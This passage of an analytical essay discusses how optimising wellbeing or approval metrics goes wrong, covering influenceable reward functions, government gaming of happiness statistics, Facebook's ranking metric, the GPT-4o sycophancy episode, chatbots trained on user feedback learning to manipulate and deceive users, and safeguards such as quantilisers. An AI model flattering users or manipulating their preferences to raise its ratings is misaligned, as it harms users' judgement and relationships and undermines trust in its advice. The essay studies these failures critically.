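Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem formally. In a standard model, an AI system tries to maximise the sum of the scores for each step of a plan, using one fixed scoring function, *R*. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on *θ* (theta), which stands for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including wants, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ*. The total over *T* steps is then

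total = *R*_θ(step 1) + … + *R*_θ(step *T*)

and someone has to decide which *θ* to use for each step. Three of the possible rules are:

- initial preferences: judge every step by what the person wanted at the start
- current preferences: judge each step by what the person wants at that moment
- final preferences: judge every step by what the person wants at the end

Suppose an AI assistant plans the next two years for Ruth. It can help her study for a year and then work as a nurse, which leaves her wants unchanged. It can distract her with entertainment for a year, after which she has lost interest in nursing and likes the shop. Or it can lecture her for a year about the foolishness of ambition. She hates the lectures at the time, but by the second year she likes the shop and is grateful for them. With invented scores for each year, the totals are:

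| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her study | 2 + 6 = **8** | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Distract her | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 7 = **12** | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Lecture her | −4 + 0 = −4 | −4 + 7 = 3 | 8 + 7 = **15** |

Each rule picks a different plan. The shop job in the second year scores 0 by Ruth's original wants and 7 by her new ones, and the lectures score −4 at the time but 8 in retrospect.

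Judging by people's initial preferences gives the most attractive answer here, but it can trap them. If someone starts out endorsing unhealthy habits of thought, a therapy chatbot that follows this rule will encourage those habits, even if the person would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the chatbot's record of the person's preferences may not help, because by then those same preferences may be stronger.

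The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he hates it.

Judging a system by people's current preferences rewards it for making them easier to please. In another example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once his views have changed, he scores each further exposure at +100. The system's total score is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

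Planning over a shorter period would remove that incentive but could create others. For example, clickbait wins attention now but loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Judging a system by people's final preferences gives it the most freedom to manipulate them, because it can ignore every objection except those that remain at the end. In Bob's case, this rule rewards manipulation even if the plan has only one step. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is similar and can reward flattery.

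Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One cautious rule allows a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. This would rule out lecturing Ruth, since she objects to it now. But it might also rule out helping her study, because if she came to love the shop, she would rather stay there. She could therefore lose her training because of preferences she would have only if the assistant gave them to her.

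A better formula might not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story can make the influence on Bob seem desirable even when all the numbers stay the same, for example if the system is a teacher introducing a reluctant student to music he comes to love. Deciding whether an influence is legitimate therefore requires information that the scores don't contain, such as whether the person agreed to it and whether anyone deceived them. People often manage without a general theory when they help friends whose wants are changing, and Carroll and colleagues hope AI systems can learn to help acceptably without one too.

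### Whether governments would manipulate a happiness target

Governments can influence both the people they survey and the survey itself. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, object that proposals to maximise national happiness assume a benevolent government. In their model, politicians who feel secure pursue their own goals, including personal gain and their party's ideology, while those who fear losing office pursue votes.

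Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, describe how a government could improve its happiness figures. It could change the weights in an index, or leave prisoners, people with mental illness or residents without legal status out of the survey. If it couldn't alter an existing index, it could publish a new one that suited it better, since such surveys are cheap.

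There are precedents in economic statistics. In the 1980s the British government tied the headline unemployment figure to the number of people claiming benefits, and all but one of a long series of rule changes lowered it. Several European governments, most notably Greece's and Italy's, used accounting tricks to meet the deficit and debt limits for joining the euro.

Citizens might manipulate the figures too. If unhappy regions received more money, a resident might rate their satisfaction 2 instead of 6. In a regional survey of 1,000 people, that would lower the average by only 0.004 points, so one person has little to gain, but a mayor could encourage many people to do it. The incentive is stronger when the answer affects someone's own payment. If courts gave less compensation to accident victims who regained their satisfaction quickly, victims would have a reason to report that they were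 still miserable.

People usually reply that an independent statistics office can limit the government's influence. Frey and Stutzer themselves suggest an independent body, modelled on independent central banks, and surveys with no link to particular policies. But they say the effectiveness of such rules has yet to be tested. *Happiness and public policies fundamental issues* (2022), a report on a national happiness index, concludes that constitutional rules can reduce political distortion but can't eliminate it.

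Barrington-Leigh (2021), in *Life satisfaction and sustainability*, proposes dividing the work further, with statistical agencies measuring life satisfaction and scientists and civil society maintaining a public database of how much different circumstances affect it. A minister who wanted to exaggerate a policy's benefits would then have to influence both the survey and the database, and outsiders could check the calculations.

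The case of English hospitals supports keeping measurement separate from delivery. The trusts supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings, and a separate survey of patients produced very different results. Frey and Stutzer's precedents don't show that governments should stop collecting the figures. Britain still needs to know how many people are unemployed, and Frey and Stutzer support publishing happiness indicators as long as governments don't try to maximise them.

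An independent office can set the survey's wording, question order and sample, which protects well against changes to how people answer and who is counted. It has much less power over the standards people judge their lives by, or what they want. If a government used schools and broadcasters to persuade people to expect less, the office could follow every rule and still correctly report that people had become more satisfied.

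## What AI systems trained on human ratings have shown

As far as anyone knows, no government has told an AI system to maximise a national wellbeing index. The nearest evidence comes from systems that companies trained to win people's attention or approval, often believing that this meant users were better off. Google, for example, treated longer viewing times on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer cited by Thomas and Uminsky, this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who think the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

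### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to how it ranked posts. Its head of News Feed said the feed would become more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. It would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and show those first.

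Facebook also had a commercial reason. According to Metz, a CNN reporter who saw internal documents, people were liking, commenting and resharing less in late 2017. That December, Facebook planned a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which gave each interaction points and took into account how the people involved knew each other.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, lists some of the points Facebook used to rank posts. A like earned 1 point, a reshare 5 and a written comment between 15 and 30, depending partly on its length. Suppose a photo of a friend's new baby gets 100 likes and two short comments, scoring 100 + 2 × 15 = 130. An article that starts a quarrel gets 20 likes, five reshares and ten short comments, scoring 20 + 5 × 5 + 10 × 15 = 195. Leaving aside the adjustment for relationships, the article ranks higher, because an insulting comment can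 earn as many points as a congratulatory one.

Facebook seems to have been willing to let people spend less time on its site. Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reports that changes the company had made by the end of January cut that time by roughly 5%. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, expected the changes to lead people to interact with each other more.

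After Facebook changed its algorithm, users often interacted by arguing. The Wall Street Journal (2021) describes a complaint from Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the newspaper's account of research by Facebook's own staff, which found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it earned comments. Staff warned that the change was making the platform angrier. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports that NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found divisive topics doing better after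 the change.

This is good evidence that the metric rewarded quarrels, but weaker evidence that it made anyone's life worse. American politics was bitter in 2018 anyway, and Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook made a similar point in its defence. People can also lose their tempers online and still have good lives. The clearest failure was in the measure itself, because Facebook called the interactions meaningful but scored them by number, type and length. Comments may have been a fair sign of friendship until publishers had a reason to provoke them, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

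### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies can ask for approval directly by inviting users to give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but OpenAI found in April 2025 that this can also go wrong. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

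OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that were rated highly. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

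Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at this stage, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It decided to release the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

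The episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of the cause. It also doesn't show how the update affected users' wellbeing. But it does show how a test can repeat the error it is supposed to catch. If users reward flattery during training, a trial that asks other users what they like will probably reward it too.

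### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and what effects it has. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the figure may not describe today's systems.

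The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the approving answers, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

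| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the answer's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, with the answer credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

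In all three experiments, participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as objective. Telling participants that an answer came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

People who are less willing to apologise don't necessarily have worse lives, however. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in their preprint that they chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral answer. The gap could therefore come partly from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so.

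### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about situations in which its approval might do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

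| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher, and the difference grew |
| Feeling better after a conversation | Higher |
| Preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale |
| Emotional wellbeing | No clear difference |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |

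An optimiser's choice of chatbot would depend on which measure it used. If it learned from how people felt after each conversation, it would choose the sycophantic one. If it learned from their emotional wellbeing over the three weeks, it would favour neither. It would choose the neutral one only if it learned from their satisfaction with other people.

That last difference is small, at 0.20 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the sycophantic chatbot's user would be the less satisfied one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. The researchers had also planned this measure as exploratory rather than as one of their main tests, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Three of the four main outcomes, including intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, showed no clear difference.

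It is also unclear whether participants' social lives got worse. They spent as much time with other people as before, and the drop in satisfaction seems to have come from comparing people with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one. Their friends may have been as kind as before but looked worse beside a chatbot that always agreed. A survey can't easily tell apart a rise in people's standards and a real decline in friendship. But higher standards can still do harm if they lead people to neglect their friends later, which a three-week trial might not reveal.

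In a further experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two sets of results are compatible, but this experiment adds to the suspicion that part of the effect in their experiments came from the disapproving answers.

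People may choose the sycophantic chatbot even when they can easily avoid it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A simple preference measure would rank the sycophantic chatbot first, and supporters of that measure could fairly say that adults are free to choose pleasant company over good advice. An informed preference theorist would ask whether the participants would choose the same chatbot after seeing the results of the three-week trial.

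### Training directly on feedback

In the preceding experiments, researchers told the chatbot to flatter people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines what happens when a model can discover for itself what earns good ratings. In its experiments, models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate and deceive users. The training method combined well-known techniques, so a company could build something similar without inventing anything new.

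An average rating can hide manipulation that affects only a few people. Suppose 98 of a chatbot's 100 users rate its honest advice 8 out of 10, while the other two, who want encouragement to keep gambling, rate it 4. The average is 7.92. If the chatbot learns to encourage those two and they rate it 10, the average rises to 8.04, so training rewards the chatbot for finding users who give high ratings to advice that harms them. The other 98 users see no change, and someone who samples a few conversations will probably miss the problem.

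The 2024 work also points out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for forms of user feedback. This is suggestive, but a handful of cases can't show that the training caused the harm, since people already in distress may be drawn to companion chatbots. The experiments show what such training can produce, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

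### Rewarding long-term wellbeing

One remedy is to reward an assistant for what happens to people later. After withdrawing its GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret. But satisfaction with a chatbot is not the same as satisfaction with life, and someone who depends on its flattery may stay satisfied with it for years.

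Timing is part of the difficulty. In *Positive AI*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out that wellbeing changes slowly while companies adjust AI systems quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its faulty update within four days of releasing it, whereas the trial of sycophantic chatbots took three weeks and still couldn't show whether the effects would last.

Numbers are less of an obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

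people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Life satisfaction has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so detecting a difference of 0.05 points would take about 16 × (2 ÷ 0.05)² = 25,600 people in each group. That is beyond most university researchers, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. A company with that many users could randomly give two groups different versions of an assistant and ask about their lives six months later. The harder problems would be persuading people to keep using the same version and making sure that those who stopped answering were not the ones the assistant had harmed.

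Some results for assistants that don't flatter are encouraging. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 75% of participants who received the disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received approval. The flattering answers scored only about 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the three-week trial, people with the neutral chatbot were more satisfied with their social lives than those with the sycophantic one, and their emotional wellbeing was no worse. A company could therefore make its assistant less flattering without making its users noticeably unhappier.

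These results compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they don't show that people are better off with a good assistant than with none. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, found relatively little research on how chatbots affect mental health and flourishing. They note that one randomised trial compared different ways of talking to a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group without a chatbot. The three-week trial did include such a group, but it mainly reports comparisons between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. Other tests, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark, score a model's answers and don't measure how it affects its users' lives.

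Ruan and colleagues propose judging AI systems by their "return on flourishing", which is how much they improve people's lives compared with what would have happened otherwise, relative to the money, risks and lost opportunities involved. The measure would cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and a large gain in one could not offset serious harm in another. An assistant that saved people money while isolating them from their friends would fail. The measure would catch some of the harms that ratings miss, but nobody has yet tested it in a trial or established what weights it should use. Ruan and colleagues say it isn't ready to serve as an AI system's reward.

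### Predicting satisfaction instead of asking

A company or government might use a language model to predict survey answers instead of running a survey. The model could estimate how satisfied a person is from their age, income, health and job. This would be cheap and almost immediate, and it could cover countries that rarely run surveys. But an optimiser trained on these predictions would maximise the satisfaction the model predicts, even where the predictions are wrong.

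*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people from 64 countries, using a description of each person. The predictions were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The researchers had fitted the regression to other people's answers in the same survey but gave the language models no answers. The regression therefore had an advantage, which is also a reason to keep running surveys.

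All the methods made their largest errors on the people who most needed help, those who rated their lives at 4 or below, and the language models did worst on this group. The language models were also less accurate in poorer countries with less internet access, probably because less of their training text came from there. After the researchers accounted for people's circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1 point above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point either way. They put Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average, although people there reported some of the lowest satisfaction in the survey. A charity that used these predictions to decide where to work could easily overlook all three countries.

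The models also gave too much weight to education and democracy when predicting life satisfaction, and too little to income and a sense of freedom. Suppose a government can afford either a training scheme that would raise life satisfaction by 0.1 points or a reform that would raise it by 0.3 by giving workers more control over their time. A model with these biases might predict a larger gain from the training and recommend it. If the government then evaluated the scheme by describing the better-educated population to the same model, the model would predict that people had become more satisfied. A survey could have revealed the mistake, but the same bias would affect the model's evaluation every year.

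Correcting such errors is difficult. When the researchers told one model that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is usually lower than in most other regions, its predictions there improved, but its predictions for Latin America also changed. They also gave the models fabricated research about imaginary influences on satisfaction, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur as a companion. Three of the four models extended the invented findings to similar phrases that the fabricated research hadn't included. Anyone who controls the text a model is given may therefore be able to change its estimates of people's satisfaction.

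Newer models do better in some respects. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six of them in September 2026 on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied on average. They also correctly predicted that answers vary more among poor people than among most richer people, more among unemployed people than among employed people, and more among those who felt they had little control over their lives than among those who felt they had more. Researchers could use such predictions to decide which groups to survey most carefully.

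But the models made people look much more alike than they are. Within income groups, life satisfaction had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points in the survey. The predictions varied 24% to 60% less, with standard deviations from 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash down to 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna. This is partly because the models were asked for a single best guess. If three people with the same job, income and health rate their lives at 2, 6 and 7, a model that sees only those facts may guess 5 for all of them, which gets the average right but misses the person who is miserable. The ordinary regressions that Powdthavee tried had the same weakness, so better language models may not remove it.

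A system can have high overall accuracy and still be poor at identifying people in small categories. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports a system that classified people's life satisfaction correctly 93.8% of the time, but its macro F1 score, which gives each category equal weight regardless of size, was only 73%. If 90% of a population is satisfied, a program that labels everyone satisfied will be right 90% of the time without identifying a single dissatisfied person, and its macro F1 score will be about 47%.

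Predictions also create a new way to cheat. When Powdthavee changed only the income position in people's descriptions, Claude Sonnet 5's estimate of their life satisfaction rose by 0.154 points for each step up a ten-step scale. An official could therefore get a better score by moving people up the income scale in the records given to the model, without making anyone richer or persuading anyone to give a higher rating.

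## Safeguards and what each one protects against

An independent statistics office can stop a minister from rewording a survey, but it has no power to tell him that his target leaves out something important, such as parks. The other safeguards are just as specialised, so the choice between them depends on which failure is most worrying.

### Broader indices

Kimball and his colleagues expect a life satisfaction target to backfire if the question gives some parts of life too little weight. They suggest asking about many parts of life and using people's own choices to set the weights. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) proposed such an index, and *Challenges in Constructing a Survey-Based Well-Being Index* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) discusses the problems a government would have to solve before building one.

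Each respondent first rates many aspects of life, such as their family's happiness and their sense of purpose. The survey then offers choices between small changes, for example four more points of one aspect or five more points of another. These choices show how much an extra point of each aspect is worth to that person. The index is

index = *v*₁*w*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*w*ₙ

where each *w* is the person's rating of an aspect and each *v* is the value of one more point of it. National income statistics combine bread and haircuts in much the same way, using prices. Nobody sells a sense of purpose, so the survey choices replace the price. Suppose a policy adds 2 points to someone's sense of purpose and takes 1 point from their financial security. If they value a point of security three times as much as a point of purpose, the index changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the policy has made them worse off.

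In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million such choices from 3,358 American online workers. Their main estimates come from the 896 people who answered about all 126 aspects in the analysis. Family, financial security and health ranked highest. Parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect, while a point of life satisfaction was valued only about twice as much as the average. A point may mean different things for different aspects, but the ranking was nearly the same when the researchers measured changes relative to the usual spread of answers.

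People may also have chosen what made them look good. Aspects that are embarrassing to want got lower values, but this explained only 15% of the variation. Feeling generous ranked 107th of the 126 aspects, and we would expect people trying to impress to rank it higher.

Global public goods ranked in the bottom tenth, so an index with these weights would do little to protect people abroad or future generations. The index corrects for what a life satisfaction question misses in respondents' own lives, but it protects other people only to the extent that respondents care about them.

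Several problems remain even for the respondents. If the list includes both how much you like your life and how much you enjoy it, the index may count the same thing twice. One possible test is to ask people how much they value the two together. If they value the combination less than the sum of the parts, the parts overlap. Splitting an aspect into several questions may also inflate its weight, so a list with eight questions about health could favour hospitals more than a list with one would. When people imagine more purpose in their lives, they may also imagine more happiness, even when told to hold it constant. And the index describes one person, so a government would still need a rule for combining different people's results.

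Maximising the index creates a further problem, because its weights are reliable only for small changes. Suppose the town that splits ten units between incomes and parks starts with one unit for incomes and nine for parks. An extra unit of incomes then adds welfare at a rate of 0.50, and an extra unit of parks at 0.17. An index with those weights leaves nothing out and is correct on the day of the survey. But if the weights stay fixed, a government that maximised the index would spend all ten units on incomes, and true welfare would fall from 4.00 to 3.16. To avoid this, the town would have to move a little money at a time, repeating the survey and updating the weights after each move. It would then stop near the best split of five and five.

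No government has yet based its decisions on such an index. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues call the approach promising in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* (2020), but say that wellbeing indicators aren't ready to compete with the traditional ones. In 2025 they were still preparing a measure based on 16 aspects of wellbeing.

### Limits on trade-offs

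A weighted sum lets a large gain in one area cancel a serious loss in another. The geometric mean, which the Human Development Index uses, makes this harder, especially when the lowest score is very low.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores language models' answers to 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions, including ones about anatomy and personal finance, have a correct answer. For the rest, AI judges grade the model's advice. None of the 28 models tested reached 90 out of 100, a threshold the researchers acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

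The geometric mean discourages neglect of any one area but does not prevent it. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72, even though it scored only 43 for faith. The plain average of its seven scores is 73.4, so using the geometric mean lowered its overall score by less than two points. If its faith score had been 10, the geometric mean would have been 58 and the plain average 69. A model that halved its score in one area could make up the loss by raising the other six by about 12% each.

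A geometric mean also gives little protection against low scores that have already been averaged with higher ones. The benchmark gives a harmful piece of advice 0, but then averages it with the other answers. If 98 answers score 80 and two harmful ones score 0, the average is still 78.4. Averaging across people can hide low scores in the same way. Suppose Mira scores 9 for health and 1 for safety, and Jon scores 1 for health and 9 for safety. The average is 5 for each measure, so the geometric mean of the averages is also 5. Taking the geometric mean for each person first gives √(9 × 1) = 3 for both, which describes their lives much better.

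Minimum levels are stricter. If the town must spend at least three units on parks, a government that cares only about incomes will spend seven on incomes, and true welfare will be 4.38 instead of 3.16. But it will also cut parks to exactly three, because it treats everything above the minimum as money to spend elsewhere. Minimums also protect only the things someone thought to set them for. Anything else is as exposed as the attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser drives to their lowest level.

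Ruan and colleagues want their return on flourishing to prevent large gains from hiding serious harm, but their formula allows exactly that. It defines flourishing, *F*, as a weighted sum of the measure's six kinds of wellbeing, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, an assistant that raised its users' financial wellbeing by 12 points and lowered their relational wellbeing by 6 would raise *F* by 1. The objective they suggest for AI systems goes further:

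*R* = *α*Π + *β*F

Here Π is profit, engagement or some other conventional target, and *α* and *β* are weights. A profitable enough system could therefore raise *R* while *F* fell.

A separate set of approval rules provides the protection. An organisation should normally adopt a system only if the overall return is positive, no area falls below an agreed minimum and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under different weights, and no feasible alternative should do better. In one invented example, a company's new AI system raises output by 15% but leaves workers with less autonomy and security, so the company has to redesign it.

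These rules are sensible, but they would play no part in training a system to maximise *R*. The system would learn to trade friendships for money, and reviewers would have to notice this afterwards. Including the minimums in the training objective would come closer to what Ruan and colleagues want, though it would also create an incentive to push each area down to its minimum.

### Limits on optimisation

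Another approach keeps the flawed score but limits how hard anyone pursues it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantiliser. It addresses cases such as an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A maximiser takes the option with the highest score. A quantiliser starts from the options that people would ordinarily choose, ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of those at random. If *q* is 10%, it never makes any option more than ten times as likely as it would ordinarily be. This gives a limit on harm:

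expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If one of 1,000 ordinary programmes would do 1,000 points of harm and the rest none, picking at random gives an expected harm of 1 point. If an error gives the harmful programme the highest score, a maximiser will choose it and do 1,000 points of harm. A quantiliser with *q* at 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, so the expected harm is 10 points.

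The quantiliser also reduces the harm from the coding mistakes that added 5 points to ten of 1,000 programmes. The highest scorers in that example had an average true benefit of 0.50, but a random pick from the top 100 would average 0.91. If the mistakes had affected 100 programmes, those programmes would have filled the top tenth, and the average would have fallen to 0.50. The fraction *q* therefore has to be comfortably larger than the share of badly overrated options.

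The limit on harm is simple arithmetic, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Ordinary behaviour is safe enough that ten times its expected harm would be tolerable.
- The list of ordinary options is accurate, including how often people choose each one.
- Harm can't be negative, so one option's benefits don't cancel another's damage.
- An option does the same harm whoever chooses it. A quiet back road stops being harmless if a navigation system sends everyone down it.

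The tenfold limit applies to a single decision, and a series of decisions can exceed it. If a council makes five decisions, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence can become up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as before. Closing five bus routes could cut off a village, even though closing one may do little damage. To keep the tenfold limit, the council would have to apply the method to whole plans rather than to each decision separately.

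Thomas and Uminsky point out that quantilisers give up some of the benefit of maximising and depend on knowing what a safe starting set looks like. Suppose one of 1,000 charities does 500 points of good, the others do 1 point each, and the scores are accurate. A maximiser gains 500 points, and a quantiliser with *q* at 10% gains about 6 on average. Someone who believes the best charities are hundreds of times better than the rest has good reason to reject the method, unless they also distrust the scores at the top.

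A charity evaluator could do this with a spreadsheet and a lottery. It could also draw ten ordinary programmes at random and fund the best one, which gives the same tenfold limit. Training an AI system to behave this way is harder, and a contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem. Public bodies would face a different difficulty, because few residents would be happy to learn that their clinic had missed out on funding in a random draw.

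### Protecting the measurement

Limiting optimisation does not protect against false data, but independent surveys can help reveal it. Doubts about England's official waiting times emerged partly because someone other than the hospitals had asked patients how long they had waited.

The general rule is to keep the measure used for evaluation separate from the one that people or AI systems try to raise. An independent body collects the evaluation measure, and no pay, budget or AI training depends on it. If the targeted measure rises and the evaluation measure doesn't, someone investigates. The English hospitals and the EvalStop system provide evidence that a separate measure can catch gaming, although neither involved a measure of wellbeing.

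The two measures should be different in kind, or they may share the same error. OpenAI's trial users seem to have liked the flattering model, as did the users who gave it a thumbs-up. If the council persuades Ruth, the shop worker who wants to be a nurse, to give up on nursing, her life satisfaction and preference satisfaction may both rise, so neither would reveal what the council did. Counting the nursing courses she could attend would at least show that her options hadn't improved, though it wouldn't detect the persuasion.

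An evaluation measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used to select programmes. If a funder tests 200 useless programmes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. If the funder then keeps only those ten, it has started optimising the measure. It is better to save the measure for a few finalists and to replace it from time to time.

Changed standards need extra questions. Calibration questions, such as those about grey circles, can show that people have begun to use the numbers differently, but Ruth's ratings of circles wouldn't move if she merely came to expect less from a job. In their 2017 discussion, Benjamin and colleagues suggest asking the same people to rate fixed imaginary situations in every survey, and asking them directly whether their lives have changed. The answers might look like this:

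| | Before | If only her standards fell | If her life improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's rating of her own life | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Her rating of an imaginary shop worker | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Has your life got better? | | No | Yes |

Real answers would be messier because people misremember their past lives, and a government that knew the imaginary cases could influence how people saw them. A change of standards can also be good for someone, as it was for the perfectionist in therapy. Researchers can therefore use these questions to detect a change, but not to judge whether it is good. Benjamin and colleagues describe fixed imaginary cases as undertested, so it is too early to rely on them to correct scores.

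### Dashboards, deliberation and local choice

Governments can also use a dashboard, which shows several indicators side by side instead of combining them into one number. *Subjective and Objective Measures in a National Wellbeing Framework* (Dalziel, Saunders and Saunders, 2023) describes how New Zealand's statistics office keeps a national set of indicators while the country's Treasury maintains two frameworks, the Living Standards Framework and He Ara Waiora.

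A set of indicators is harder to game than a single one. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. They also recommend collecting people's own accounts and involving those whom a decision affects most. Doing so is one of the few safeguards against omissions that nobody foresaw. For example, no target covered follow-up appointments for eye patients, but patients who were losing their sight could have told managers what was happening.

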